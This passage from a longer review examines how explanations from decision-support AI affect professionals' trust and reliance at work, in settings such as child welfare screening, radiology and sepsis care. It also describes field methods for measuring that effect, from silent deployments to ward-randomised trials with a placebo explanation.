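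The county had deliberately told workers little about the formula, because the tool's designers feared they would adjust the data to get the score they wanted. This risk rarely arises in laboratory studies, since participants usually cannot change the AI's inputs. If a county added explanations, they might improve some decisions but also lead workers to distort some of the data.

Eleven of the intensive-care clinicians said they would want to examine the patient before deciding, for example by raising the patient's legs or using ultrasound to see whether more fluid would help. One said that if the AI disagreed, they would "walk into the room" and do these tests. The study could not offer that option, so clinicians who would have examined the patient at work had to choose between their own opinion and the AI's advice.

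### Time pressure

Checking advice takes time, so busy people may ignore the AI's advice or accept it unchecked. In all three radiology departments, the AI's results often differed from the radiologist's first opinion and left the radiologist less certain. Only those diagnosing lung cancer regularly took the results into account in their final decisions. They investigated how the AI's result related to what they had seen themselves, which took a lot of time when they were already overworked. In the other two departments, radiologists either ignored the results or accepted them without much thought.

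The three departments that Lebovitz and colleagues compared all had opaque AI tools, so opacity alone cannot explain why only one department used its tool. The difference may be due to how much time each department had and was willing to spend. But the departments also had different tools and diagnosed different conditions, so the comparison cannot separate these causes.

In Thailand, the AI itself slowed the nurses down. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, the system was more than 90% accurate and could in principle give a result in under ten minutes. But the nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images as unreadable. Slow internet connections caused further delays. One nurse said patients had been waiting since six in the morning, but the clinic had screened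 only ten in the first two hours.

Patients whose pictures the system rejected had to see a specialist on another day, which frustrated nurses who could see no sign of disease. Beede (2020) explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* that the team later had eye specialists review these pictures before anybody had to travel. An explanation such as "image too dark" might have helped a nurse retake the picture, but it would not have fixed the lighting or spared the patient the trip.

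Some clinicians would rather not have explanations when they are busy. In *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications for computerised interpretation*, Hughes-Noehrer, Channer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 23 UK clinicians about software that interprets electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity). An emergency doctor said, "I actually want to know less, because we are overwhelmed".

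### Colleagues

People at work discuss the AI with colleagues and have to justify their decisions, so an explanation may be useful as an argument even to someone who has already decided. The Thai nurses hoped to use the AI's results this way. Several told Beede and colleagues that doctors at their clinics dismissed their readings of the pictures ("They don't believe us"). They expected a matching result from the AI to give their opinion more weight, though the doctors may not have been persuaded.

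The Allegheny workers shared an open office and often discussed puzzling scores, although the official procedure assigned just one call screener and one supervisor to each report. One supervisor decided against investigating a family with a middling score of 13, partly to avoid burdening the caseworkers who would have to carry out the investigation. When supervisors ordered an investigation because of a high score, they found it hard to justify to caseworkers, who could not see the score. Several workers wanted the tool to provide reasons that they could pass on. A questionnaire about the supervisor's own trust in the AI would miss this use of an explanation.

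### Responsibility and liability

People who are accountable for mistakes may trust an AI with some decisions but not others. In *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025) interviewed five of the nine psychologists who screen applicants for an online clinic in Denmark. The psychologists tested an AI on four invented patients; the clinic did not yet use it routinely. The AI estimated which of four treatments suited each patient, and showed the uncertainty of its prediction and the questionnaire answers that counted for and against it.

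The explanations helped the psychologists. For one patient with low scores on every questionnaire, the AI suggested treatment for a specific phobia, mainly because the patient had ticked a box about having one. Several psychologists had overlooked that answer until they saw the explanation. The psychologists also understood the display because it used questionnaire scores they already knew how to interpret.

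The psychologists were willing to let the AI send clear cases on to an interview, but not to let it diagnose anyone or turn anyone away. One was less hesitant if the AI "confirms and does not reject". They also worried that it could not read what applicants had written in their own words, which might mention suicidal thoughts. The clinic cannot treat people at high risk of suicide, so an automatic invitation could waste the time of somebody who needed help elsewhere. A single trust rating would not separate the psychologists' confidence in the predictions from their refusal to let the AI reject people.

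The study had five participants who already viewed AI favourably, so it cannot show how common such attitudes are. It also suggests that trust can grow for a poor reason. One psychologist came to trust the AI more "because I agree with it, or it agrees with me", but the psychologist and the AI could agree and both be wrong.

The UK clinicians likewise thought that they, not a computer, should remain responsible for the patient. Fear of a lawsuit might make a doctor follow the AI to have a defence if the patient came to harm, or ignore it to avoid having to defend a decision that nobody could explain. These interviews give little indication of which is more common, since they dealt with attitudes to responsibility and not with decisions made under threat of legal action.

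### Rules about overriding

A rule can increase reliance without increasing trust. If a report in Allegheny County scores 18 or more, the default is to investigate. A supervisor who disagrees has to follow an override procedure and give written reasons. An analytics team also holds monthly meetings about how often staff override the tool. Workers did not know of any official limit on overrides, but felt that in some months they had exceeded an unspoken one.

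Some workers admitted to following the score against their own judgement. One explained, "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool". The written reasons were partly meant to make people think and to collect feedback on mistakes, but workers found them tedious and rarely received a useful reply. They believed they now disagreed with the tool less often, partly because they had given up trying to improve it. A researcher who saw only the county's records might mistake the drop in disagreement for growing trust.

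Such rules could also hide the effect of an explanation. Suppose workers privately disagree with 30 out of 100 high scores but override only the 10 they feel surest about. An explanation then convinces them that the score was right in 15 of the other 20 cases. They now agree with 85 of the scores instead of 70, but the records still show 10 overrides. In a laboratory study with no penalty for disagreeing, the same explanation would have reduced overrides from 30 to 15.

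### A history with the tool

Participants in an experiment usually use the AI for the first time. Professionals may have used a tool for years or heard about it from teachers and colleagues, and that affects how they read its explanations. For example, computers have been interpreting ECGs since the 1950s and the feature is now standard, but most of the clinicians whom Hughes-Noehrer and colleagues interviewed did not trust it. One called it "wildly inaccurate", and several had learned during their training to ignore it. A junior doctor described being terrified when the machine reported a serious heart attack that the doctor could not find on the recording.

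In Allegheny County, a supervisor ran the tool several times on the same report and saw the score drop from 14 to 7 for no apparent reason. Experiences like this led some workers to think the tool was unreliable. An explanation might have revealed the cause, but workers who had already lost confidence in the tool might not have believed the explanation.

The UK clinicians were much more hopeful about future AI. They liked a display that coloured the important parts of an ECG, but most did not particularly want to know how an algorithm reached its answer, as long as it was highly accurate. A few wanted explanations, to learn the algorithm's weaknesses or to reassure patients. *Critical Engagement* (2025) argues that clinicians should be able to understand how an AI reached its recommendation, so they can decide whether to change their own judgement.

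The two positions conflict less than they seem to. If an AI is almost never wrong, an explanation has few mistakes to reveal. But the clinicians' complaints about their current software show that they cannot take accuracy for granted. They were asked to imagine a future AI they had never used. Their answers also do not show whether they would want explanations from an AI that was right about 80% of the time.

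Some of the intensive-care clinicians said they would read the research behind the AI to decide whether to trust it before using it. One said that a trial in a leading medical journal, for example, would help. The Danish psychologists also wanted to see data on how often the AI had been right. Participants in a typical experiment have no such evidence, so the AI's explanation may be one of the few things they can base their trust on. The same explanation might matter much less to a doctor who has read a convincing trial, so laboratory studies could overstate its effect.

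### Accepting part of a recommendation

Most measures of reliance assume that people either follow advice or reject it, but treating sepsis involves several decisions. Doctors can give fluids, vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) or both, and they can change the doses every few hours. The AI in Sivaraman and colleagues' study recommended a dose of fluids and a dose of vasopressors.

Each clinician treated the first patient without AI. They saw only the AI's recommendation for the second patient, the recommendation and a feature attribution for the third, and the recommendation and a chart comparing alternative treatments for the fourth. They rated the AI 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale with the attribution than with the recommendation alone, and said the attribution increased their confidence more. But they chose the same combination as the AI about 42% of the time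 with every version, compared with 33% without AI.

The explanations therefore improved opinions of the AI but had no visible effect on decisions. Neither result is conclusive. The clinicians all saw the versions in the same order, so they may have rated the attribution more highly because they were getting used to the system. Each version was also tested on only 24 decisions, too few to reveal a modest change in behaviour.

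The clinicians thought aloud as they worked, and their comments revealed four ways of using the AI:

| Pattern | Clinicians | How they used the AI's recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | Made every decision without being influenced |
| Negotiate | 12 | Adopted some parts and rejected, changed or postponed others |
| Consider | 3 | Accepted or rejected each one as a whole |
| Trust | 2 | Accepted at least part of every one |

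One negotiator thought the recommended dose of a vasopressor was reasonable, but preferred to start with fluids and add the drug within a couple of hours if the patient did not respond. A simple count would record this as disagreement, even though the clinician might end up doing what the AI recommended. Negotiators rated the AI as more useful than the other clinicians did, at 4.6 points compared with 2.8. But the AI did not influence half of their decisions, so partial acceptance does not mean that they relied on it heavily.

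### The case against measuring trust and reliance

Results like these led some of the same researchers to question what experiments measure. In *Over-Relying on Reliance*, Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue that research on medical AI pays too much attention to trust, reliance, acceptance and performance on the AI's task ("TRAP"). These measures work best when the AI and the clinician have the same task, such as deciding whether a scan shows a tumour, but often the AI's task is only part of what the clinician is trying to do.

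An experiment may record that a wrong AI diagnosis misled a doctor, but in a clinic the same diagnosis might prompt the doctor to order a test or see the patient again soon, and the patient might be better off. An experiment might also show the AI's advice while the doctor is deciding, even though the hospital's software would show it after the doctor had entered the order and no longer needed it. Clinicians may also use explanations in ways the researchers did not plan, such as to discuss a case with a patient or justify a decision to a colleague.

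The Allegheny tool shows that these measures can mislead when a tool predicts something other than what its users need to know. The tool estimates the chance that a judge will order a child's removal from home within two years (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024), but call screeners mainly want to know whether the child is safe now. Suppose a 15-year-old from a family with a long history of contact with the county has been missing school. A high score could be accurate because removal is fairly likely, and the screener could also be right that missing school does not put the teenager in immediate danger. Going against the score would not, by itself, make the screener's decision a case of under-reliance.

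Turchi, Mikhaylova and colleagues (2025) reached a similar view in *Ecological Validity Missing in AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Research*, after an experiment of their own. Ten dental specialists diagnosed mouth lesions from photographs, first alone and then with an AI's help. The researchers compared a screen that showed all the AI's information at once with one that revealed it in stages, which they had hoped would discourage over-reliance. The weight of advice, which measures how far people move toward the advice they receive, was higher with the staged screen (0.14 versus 0.10), though with ten people the difference could easily be due to chance. One participant said that the staged version seemed to have "a machine that thinks".

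The specialists' comments on the experiment were more informative. "We don't actually work this way," said a senior clinician, who would normally see the patient and ask about smoking, age and braces. Others said they would consult an AI only about difficult cases, but the experiment presented one case after another and asked for an immediate answer. They also cared about how confident they were and how much harm a mistake would do, and the accuracy score measured neither. Turchi and colleagues suggest adding the patient's history to future experiments, even if the AI uses only the photograph, so that clinicians can combine the two as they would at work.

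Other researchers want to change the AI's role as well as the measures. *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making* (Sokol, Fackler and Vogt, 2025) calls for tools that support doctors' reasoning instead of competing with doctors on benchmarks. *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, a 2025 press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), describes a proposal by Pranav Rajpurkar and Eric Topol to clearly separate the work of AI systems from that of radiologists. Rajpurkar says the field is "stuck between distrust and dependence".

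*Over-Relying on Reliance* does not recommend abandoning the old measures, and they can still help detect harm. Khanna and colleagues' medical students gave up correct answers when they read persuasive explanations for wrong ones, and a hospital that asked only whether staff found explanations useful could miss this. The hospital would do better to record what the AI advised, what the clinician did and what happened to the patient, and to count a further test or an early follow-up as a possible response to the advice.

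### What interviews and observation leave open

Defenders of controlled experiments can reply that what people say influences them in interviews may differ from what does. The intensive-care clinicians said explanations made the AI more useful, but their choices hardly changed. Someone who says accuracy matters more than explanation might still accept a wrong answer if it comes with a fluent explanation.

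Workers may also be unable to judge a tool's overall effect from individual cases. Some in Allegheny County thought the tool tended to give higher scores to poor families and those from disadvantaged racial groups. Rittenhouse, in research accepted for publication in May 2026, used the tool's introduction to estimate its effect on decisions, and found that the tool reduced disparities between Black and White children in both investigations and removals from home. The workers could still be right about the scores, since decisions can become more equal even if one group's scores are higher. But interviews alone could not have revealed the effect on decisions.

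Self-reports are more convincing when people describe something they did deliberately. A worker who says "I followed the score because managers were counting overrides" is in a good position to know why they did it and has little reason to invent an explanation that makes everyone involved look bad. The Allegheny interviews are therefore good evidence that rules can produce reliance without trust, although they do not show how often this happens.

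These studies are much weaker evidence about explanations. Field observation seldom isolates the effect of an explanation, because the explanation comes with a particular tool, staff and workload, or the tool gives none. Even Rittenhouse's result concerns the Allegheny tool as a whole. Premise 2 requires evidence that explanations affect trust differently at work, and these studies mostly suggest how that could happen. To measure the effect of explanations, the county would have to show the reasons for a score to some call screeners and not to others, while keeping the override rules the same for everyone.

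## Methods for studying trust outside the laboratory

Researchers can study how explanations affect trust at work using methods that range from simulations to randomised trials inside the software people use every day. The methods closest to real work are rarely used. An analysis reported by HealthDay (2026) found evaluations of clinical effectiveness for only three of the 1,357 AI medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised. Trials of these devices' explanations are probably even rarer.

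Kolbinger and Kather (2025) note in *Adaptive validation strategies for real-world clinical artificial intelligence* that technical measures often fail to predict a medical AI's clinical impact. They propose a series of study designs for moving a tool from development to clinical use. How much validation the tool needs depends on its risks (Purdue University, *New Translational Roadmap Promises Faster, Safer AI in Healthcare*). On that principle, a hospital might add explanations to a bed-planning tool after a simulation and a few interviews, but would want a randomised trial before adding them to a sepsis alert.

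### Simulation and silent deployment

In a realistic simulation, professionals work through cases with the software they would use on the job, as the doctors did in the mock intensive care unit. Researchers record their decisions, the time they take and their trust ratings. If the researchers randomly assign real explanations, placebo explanations or none, they can attribute a difference in the results to an explanation's content. But they cannot tell whether anyone would read the explanation during a real night shift. The main resource these studies require is the professionals' time.

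In a simulation, researchers can also give people wrong advice on purpose, which could harm patients in a clinic, as Lyell, Susanto and Magrabi (2025) point out in *Using simulated clinical decision-making to evaluate the benefits of AI tools*. They present three simulated studies, in which medical students prescribed drugs, emergency doctors and medical students interpreted images, and general practitioners assessed the risk of heart disease. Over-reliance can occur only when the AI is wrong, and a clinician using an AI that is right 95% of the time would see only about ten mistakes in 200 real cases. A researcher can present ten mistakes in an afternoon, but the AI will then seem much less reliable than it is.

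Researchers can also simulate a hospital on a computer, including its beds, queues and staff. *In Silico Evaluation of Algorithm-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Dorosan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reviewed this approach. The review found at least 886 studies of clinical decision support over three decades, fewer than 3% of which had simulated the wider care pathway. Such a simulation can show that an accurate warning saves no patients because intensive care has no free beds, or that a lower alert threshold gives staff more work than they can handle. The studies mostly examined effects on patients, processes and costs, and neglected the well-being of staff.

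A simulated care pathway can estimate the effects of a change in staff behaviour, but it cannot show whether explanations change trust, because the researcher has to specify how staff behave. Suppose a hospital has 20 false alarms a day, each response takes a nurse ten minutes, and explanations raise the response rate from 50% to 75%. Nurses would then spend another 50 minutes a day on false alarms, and the simulation could estimate which other patients would wait longer.

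In a silent deployment, the AI runs on real patients or applications as they arrive, but the people making the decisions do not see its output. This measures the AI's performance where people will use it. *The silent trial* reports that a model for predicting which infants had an obstructed kidney fell from an AUC of 0.90 in development to 0.50 in the hospital. The AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient with the condition above one without it, so 0.50 is no better than chance. The researchers found that the infants' ages, the affected side and the image format had all changed. After they corrected for these changes, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of patients.

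If a laboratory had tested explanations with the original data, its participants could have learned to trust a model that did not work in the hospital. A silent deployment can prevent that, but it cannot measure trust, because nobody receives the model's advice. Researchers could still store the explanations and ask specialists afterwards whether they made sense, though this seems uncommon. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* covered 75 silent evaluations and found that they overwhelmingly reported technical measures and said much less about how people would interact with the AI. A project called CANAIRI is now developing guidance for such trials, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*.

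The difficulties are mostly technical and administrative. The hospital has to connect the AI to its live records and wait for enough patients. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*, for example, describes a six-month silent deployment covering 1,052 admissions. In the United States, an ethics board also has to decide whether the AI counts as a medical device, as *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* explains.

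### Interviews, surveys and logs

Once people use the AI in their work, researchers can observe and interview them. Observation reveals behaviour that nobody thought to measure, such as the Allegheny workers' habit of rerunning the tool without one family member. It rarely isolates the effect of an explanation, for the reasons the child welfare and radiology studies illustrate. These methods take researchers many hours but don't necessarily require many participants. Ud Din and colleagues cite research suggesting that further interviews add little after about 12 interviewees.

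Repeated short surveys can show how trust develops. Each one takes staff about a minute, but the busiest people are the most likely to stop answering. A rise in trust after explanations are added to the software might also be due to growing familiarity, so researchers need a comparison group that uses the software without the explanations.

Surveys can also be a poor guide to what the AI achieves. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) examined AI Consult, a tool that uses a language model to check clinicians' notes at Penda Health's clinics in Kenya. All the surveyed clinicians who had the tool said it improved their care, and 75% called the improvement substantial. In a later randomised trial, treatment failed in 2.2% of visits with the tool and 2.0% without it, according to ReachMD. The trial also found better documentation and treatment planning, so the clinicians had some reason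 to say their care had improved, but their opinions could not show that patients' short-term results would stay the same.

Researchers can supplement surveys by recording choices that reveal trust. *Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors* (2021) describes a 13-day game in which participants decided how many cups of a product to make each day. From the third day, they could take advice from an AI, which was explained differently to different groups. They could also let the AI decide without seeing its recommendation, and on the last day they stated how much they would pay to keep the advice. Handing over the decision shows a willingness to depend on the AI, which a high trust rating does not guarantee. Although the game was not a workplace, a bank could record similar choices.

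Usage logs record what people do without asking them anything. They are inexpensive if the software already keeps them, and can cover every decision for years. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca studied how closely managers at the fashion chain Zara followed a system's price recommendations for clearance sales. According to IESE Business School, the logs covered seven sales campaigns, and most managers deviated from the recommendations more often when they had too many to check. Zara later gave managers clearer feedback on their revenue, and those who had overridden the system most began to follow it more. Because the feedback covered the results of their decisions rather than the reasons for a recommendation, this change is not evidence about explanations in the usual sense.

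Logs alone seldom show what caused a change. If a bank adds explanations in March and overrides fall in April, the cause could be the explanations, a new manager or easier applications. *DEPLOYR*, a framework for running AI models in hospital records, suggests comparing patients just above and just below the threshold at which an alert appears. Patients who score 59 and 61 out of 100 are probably much alike, so if alerts start at 60, a sudden difference in their treatment likely comes from the alert. The same method would work for explanations if the software showed clinicians every patient's score but gave reasons only for scores of 60 or more. The result would apply only to patients near the threshold.

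### Randomising inside a live system

Researchers can use a randomised comparison to measure a difference in trust during people's real work and attribute it to the explanation. They have to choose what to randomise.

Researchers can randomise by case, so that the same loan officer sees explanations for some applications and not others. This yields many comparisons quickly, and an officer's strictness affects both groups alike. But what the officer learns from one explanation may affect the next decision made without one. Researchers also cannot use this design to measure how a year with explanations changes trust in the system as a whole, because every officer has used both versions.

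Randomising by person rather than by case lets each group develop its own habits and attitudes, but it requires more people, and they may share information across groups. Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, used both approaches at Peru's environmental enforcement agency. They randomly assigned analysts to get their lists of cases from a manager or an algorithm, and separately randomised suggested completion dates for individual cases. The share of cases completed on time was 5 percentage points lower with the algorithm's lists, while suggested dates raised it by about 4 points. The experiment did not test explanations, but an agency could vary them in the same way.

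Randomising by site avoids most of the mixing between groups, but it is the most expensive option because each hospital or branch counts as one unit. In a stepped-wedge trial, every site starts without the new feature and adds it at a randomly chosen time. Researchers compare each site with its own past and with the sites that have not yet switched, which helps them separate the feature's effect from changes that affect every site, such as a flu season. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* (Fosset, Pensier and colleagues, 2026) describes a stepped-wedge trial by Manz and colleagues in which clinicians received predictions of cancer patients' risk of death and prompts to act on them. Clinicians had more conversations with high-risk patients about their goals for care. The predictions and prompts arrived together, so the trial could not separate their effects. A trial of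 explanations would have the same problem if the explanations arrived with a new AI.

The closest thing to a live test of explanations comes from a large fashion company. In *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making*, DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022) compared two models that recommended how many products to send to each store. Employees could understand how one model worked but not the other, and the two performed about equally well. When employees felt very uncertain, they accepted more recommendations from the model they could not understand and made better decisions.

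The researchers then conducted 31 interviews with 14 employees to find out why. They concluded that employees rejected some of the understandable model's recommendations because they overestimated how well they understood how it worked. Employees also accepted the opaque model because respected colleagues had helped develop and test it. The researchers needed the experiment to show that decisions got worse and the interviews to explain the reasons. However, the company compared two different models rather than one model with and without an explanation, so other differences between the models may have contributed to the result.

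### Decisions with unknown outcomes

Logs record when a loan officer overrode the AI, but often not whether the officer was right. Suppose a bank's officers and its AI disagree about 200 applications. The officers approve 100 that the AI would have refused, and 80 of those borrowers repay. They refuse the other 100, which the AI would have approved, and nobody learns whether those applicants would have repaid. The officers were right in 80 of the 200 cases (40%) if all the refused applicants would have repaid, and in 180 (90%) if none would have. Collecting more logs of the same kind would not narrow this range.

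Explanations make the problem worse because they can change who gets a loan. If they lead officers to refuse more doubtful applicants, the default rate among approved loans will fall even if most of the refused applicants would have repaid. A researcher who looked only at defaults would conclude that the explanations had improved the officers' judgement.

Approving a few refused applicants at random would narrow the range and also improve the officers' feedback. If the bank approved 20 of the 100 refused applicants and eight defaulted, the best estimate would be that the officers were right about 40 of the 100, and therefore in 60% of all 200 disagreements. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval would still run from about 50% to 72%.

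Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues applied a similar idea to pricing. In two field experiments, one covering 32,000 products in 12 countries, they blocked some of the changes that managers proposed to an algorithm's prices and let others take effect. This let them observe sales at the algorithm's price even when a manager had wanted to change it. A hospital can't block a doctor's decision to treat a patient, so it has to rely on specialists who review the case afterwards.

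### Few experts, many decisions

A study with three fraud analysts who each decide 500 orders has 1,500 decisions, but these do not provide as much information about analysts in general as 1,500 decisions by different people. One analyst may be strict about every order and another lenient. The usual correction is

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of decisions per analyst and ρ is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in decisions that comes from lasting differences between analysts. If ρ is 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 499 × 0.05 = 25.95. The 1,500 decisions are then worth about 1,500 / 25.95 ≈ 58 independent ones.

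Collecting more decisions from the same analysts adds little information. If the three analysts each decided 5,000 orders, their decisions would provide as much information as slightly fewer than 60 independent decisions. Thirty analysts deciding 50 orders each would produce 1,500 decisions, which would provide as much information as about 435 independent ones.

The correction matters for claims about analysts in general, such as how often they catch fraud. A retailer interested only in its own three analysts can use the 1,500 decisions much more fully. The correction is also too severe for a comparison in which each analyst works both with and without explanations, because a lenient analyst is lenient in both conditions. The relevant variation in that comparison is how much the effect of explanations differs between analysts. The analysts in the second fraud study used explanations differently,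 and three people are too few to estimate how much such differences matter.

The AI Consult trial was much larger, with 9,691 patients, according to epocrates, and 103 clinicians, or about 94 patients per clinician. If ρ were also 0.05 in this trial, its patients would provide about as much information as 1,700 independent patients.

### Changes during the study

People may behave differently when they know that researchers are recording what they do. This biases the comparison between groups if it affects some groups more than others. For example, officers who know they are being studied may read explanations more carefully, but only those who receive explanations can do so. The study would then exaggerate the effect of explanations, whether helpful or harmful. A placebo group helps because its members also have something to read. Researchers can also keep collecting logs after the surveys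 and interviews have ended, to see whether behaviour changes.

How an organisation introduces an AI can also affect the results. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* reports that its results depended on active efforts to get clinicians to use the tool. A hospital that merely switched on the same software might see a smaller benefit. In a trial of explanations, every group should receive equally long training, or the researchers may mistake the effect of the training for that of the explanations.

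The AI can also change during a trial. If its developer updates it halfway through, a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of the update from the effects of everything else that happened in those months. Fosset and colleagues recommend that researchers decide in advance which updates to allow, keep a record of every version, test each one before release and set conditions for withdrawing it.

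Following an AI's advice can make the advice look wrong. Fosset and colleagues give the example of a sepsis alert that prompts early treatment, after which the patient recovers. If the developer retrains the model on this patient, it may learn that such patients are at low risk. A nurse could make the same mistake and lose trust in an alert that worked, because a patient who never became seriously ill looks much like a false alarm.

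### A trial of explanations for a sepsis alert

Suppose a group of hospitals wants to know whether explanations help staff decide which sepsis alerts to trust. Researchers first run the AI for two months without showing staff its alerts, to measure how often it is right about these patients. They also test all the alert displays in a simulation that includes wrong alerts. Two wards then use the alert in a small pilot.

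Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022) wrote the DECIDE-AI guideline, *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*, for pilot studies of the early, small-scale use of AI decision support with real patients. They consulted 151 experts from 18 countries and agreed on 27 items that a report should include, 17 of them specific to AI. The guideline treats the clinicians who use the AI as study participants, along with the patients. A comparison group is optional at this stage, and researchers may improve the AI during the study if they do so safely and report the changes.

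The DECIDE-AI guideline has no item on trust or interpretability. The experts agreed that trust changes with experience and affects how much an AI influences decisions, but they found no commonly accepted way to measure it in clinical AI. Vasey and colleagues attribute the omission to a need for more research, not a lack of interest. A hospital could follow the guideline completely and still not learn whether its staff trusted the alert, so the researchers in this example have to add their own measures of trust.

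In the main trial, staff on a third of the wards see only the risk score. Staff on another third also see an explanation, such as "heart rate has risen from 84 to 118 in four hours". The rest see the score with a placebo explanation of about the same length, which states for every patient that the score uses vital signs and laboratory results from the past 24 hours. This is true but doesn't help staff assess the particular patient. A list of randomly chosen symptoms would be a stricter test, but it should be used only in the simulation because it could mislead somebody treating a real patient.

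The researchers randomise wards because nurses and doctors on a ward share patients and discuss alerts. The 30 wards are split into groups of ten, and each ward keeps the same display for a year so that trust has time to develop. The AI and its alert threshold stay the same throughout, except for urgent updates, which all wards receive on the same day.

The software records whether staff examine the patient, order tests, call a senior colleague, start treatment or dismiss the alert, and how long each step takes. The main measure is how often they start treatment within three hours, counted separately for correct alerts and false alarms. Examining a patient after a false alarm is sensible, so it does not count as over-reliance. For a random tenth of alerts, staff record their own estimate of the risk before seeing the AI's score, so researchers can check whether it changed their minds. Asking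 for an estimate every time would slow staff down and might change how they use the alerts.

In a monthly survey of their attitudes, staff say how willing they would be to act on an alert before examining the patient themselves, and how many of the next ten alerts they expect to be correct. Willingness to act is closer to trust, while the expected number allows a check on calibration. Staff also complete a longer validated scale at the start, after six months and at the end, and some give interviews.

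To determine whether each patient had sepsis, two specialists review the patient's record without knowing which display the ward had or whether the staff followed the alert. A third specialist settles disagreements. As in the loan example, the evidence is incomplete, because doctors order the most informative tests only for patients they suspect of having sepsis. The hospital therefore runs the same blood tests for a random sample of alerts, whatever the staff decide. The specialists can mark a case as uncertain, since early treatment may have hidden the evidence. They also review some patients who had no alert, to find cases the AI missed.

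This review would take 2,000 hours of specialists' time if each ward has 200 alerts in the year (6,000 in total) and two specialists each spend ten minutes on every alert. Suppose a third of alerts are correct, staff start treatment after about half of all alerts, and ρ is 0.02 between wards. The trial would then have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups if that difference is about 11 percentage points for false alarms or 12 for correct alerts. Reviewing a random half of the alerts would save 1,000 hours and raise these detectable differences only to about 12 and 15 points, because alerts from the same ward provide partly overlapping information.

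**Safety.** An independent committee examines the results every month. It can stop a display if, for example, patients with confirmed sepsis wait over 30 minutes longer for antibiotics than patients whose clinicians see only the score. Staff can always overrule the alert without penalty. If the AI becomes unreliable for one group of patients, the hospital switches the alert off for them. In an example from Fosset and colleagues, a model drifts for people aged 70 and over, and their alerts stay off until an updated version passes a seven-day silent test. Specialists can also check the advice itself. According to epocrates, specialists reviewing AI Consult judged more than 90% of 1,000 high-severity alerts safe and appropriate.

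The results might look like this invented example:

| | Score alone | Score and placebo | Score and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment after a correct alert | 70% | 75% | 80% |
| Treatment after a false alarm | 50% | 55% | 40% |
| Gap | 20 points | 20 points | 40 points |
| Willingness to act on an alert (1–7) | 4.2 | 4.8 | 4.8 |

The placebo raised willingness to act as much as the real explanation did, so the increase came from the presence of text, not its content. But only the real explanation helped staff tell correct alerts from false alarms. Treatment after false alarms differed by 15 points between the placebo and the real explanation, which is large enough for this trial to detect. The 5-point difference after correct alerts could easily be due to chance.

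Before the trial begins, the researchers should also agree with the hospital on how much worse it is to miss sepsis than to give unnecessary antibiotics, and tell the staff what they decided.

### Whether field trials are too slow

A trial like this could take two years from planning to publication, and by then the hospital might have a different AI, as Fosset and colleagues themselves point out. The AI Consult trial shows that this objection is realistic. Its results appeared in summer 2026, but the tool ran on GPT-4o, as WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reports. OpenAI had released that model two years earlier.

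The objection is strongest for questions about how accurate an AI is. A trial of explanations also measures how often people follow right and wrong advice, and researchers can combine those rates with a new model's accuracy to estimate how much explanations would help. In the earlier example with 100 cases, explanations raised the accuracy of people's decisions by 5 percentage points when the AI was right 80% of the time. If people kept following right and wrong advice at the same rates, the gain would be 8.75 points with an AI that was right 90% of the time.

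The rates may change, because people might check a better AI less and a newer language model might write more persuasive reasons for its mistakes. The hospital should therefore treat the old result as a forecast and test it, which it can do with a much smaller study. A new simulation with deliberate mistakes would take days or weeks, and a comparison randomised by case could quickly show whether staff now override the AI more or less often.

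Researchers can also design trials to allow for changes to the AI. Fosset and colleagues suggest borrowing from adaptive platform trials, which test several treatments under one set of rules and add or drop some as results come in. Researchers would add each new version of the AI as another group and drop outdated versions. In *Rethinking clinical trials for medical AI with dynamic deployments of adaptive systems*, Rosenthal, Beecy and Sabuncu (2025) go further, proposing trials in which the AI keeps learning from new data and its users while researchers monitor it continuously.

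Such designs are harder to interpret if the explanations change along with the AI. Fosset and colleagues warn that a language model can produce different text for identical requests, which makes it difficult to specify what a trial is testing. Researchers would at least have to store every explanation that staff saw. To measure the effect of explanations, they also need a group that uses the same version of the AI at the same time but sees no explanations.

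In lending, waiting to see which borrowers default may take longer than the rest of the trial. Trust also takes time to develop, so a one-month trial can't show what staff will do after a year. Long follow-up is still useful after a hospital replaces its AI, because the same staff will use the new version. A nurse who has spent a year learning to ignore one version's alerts may ignore the next version's too.
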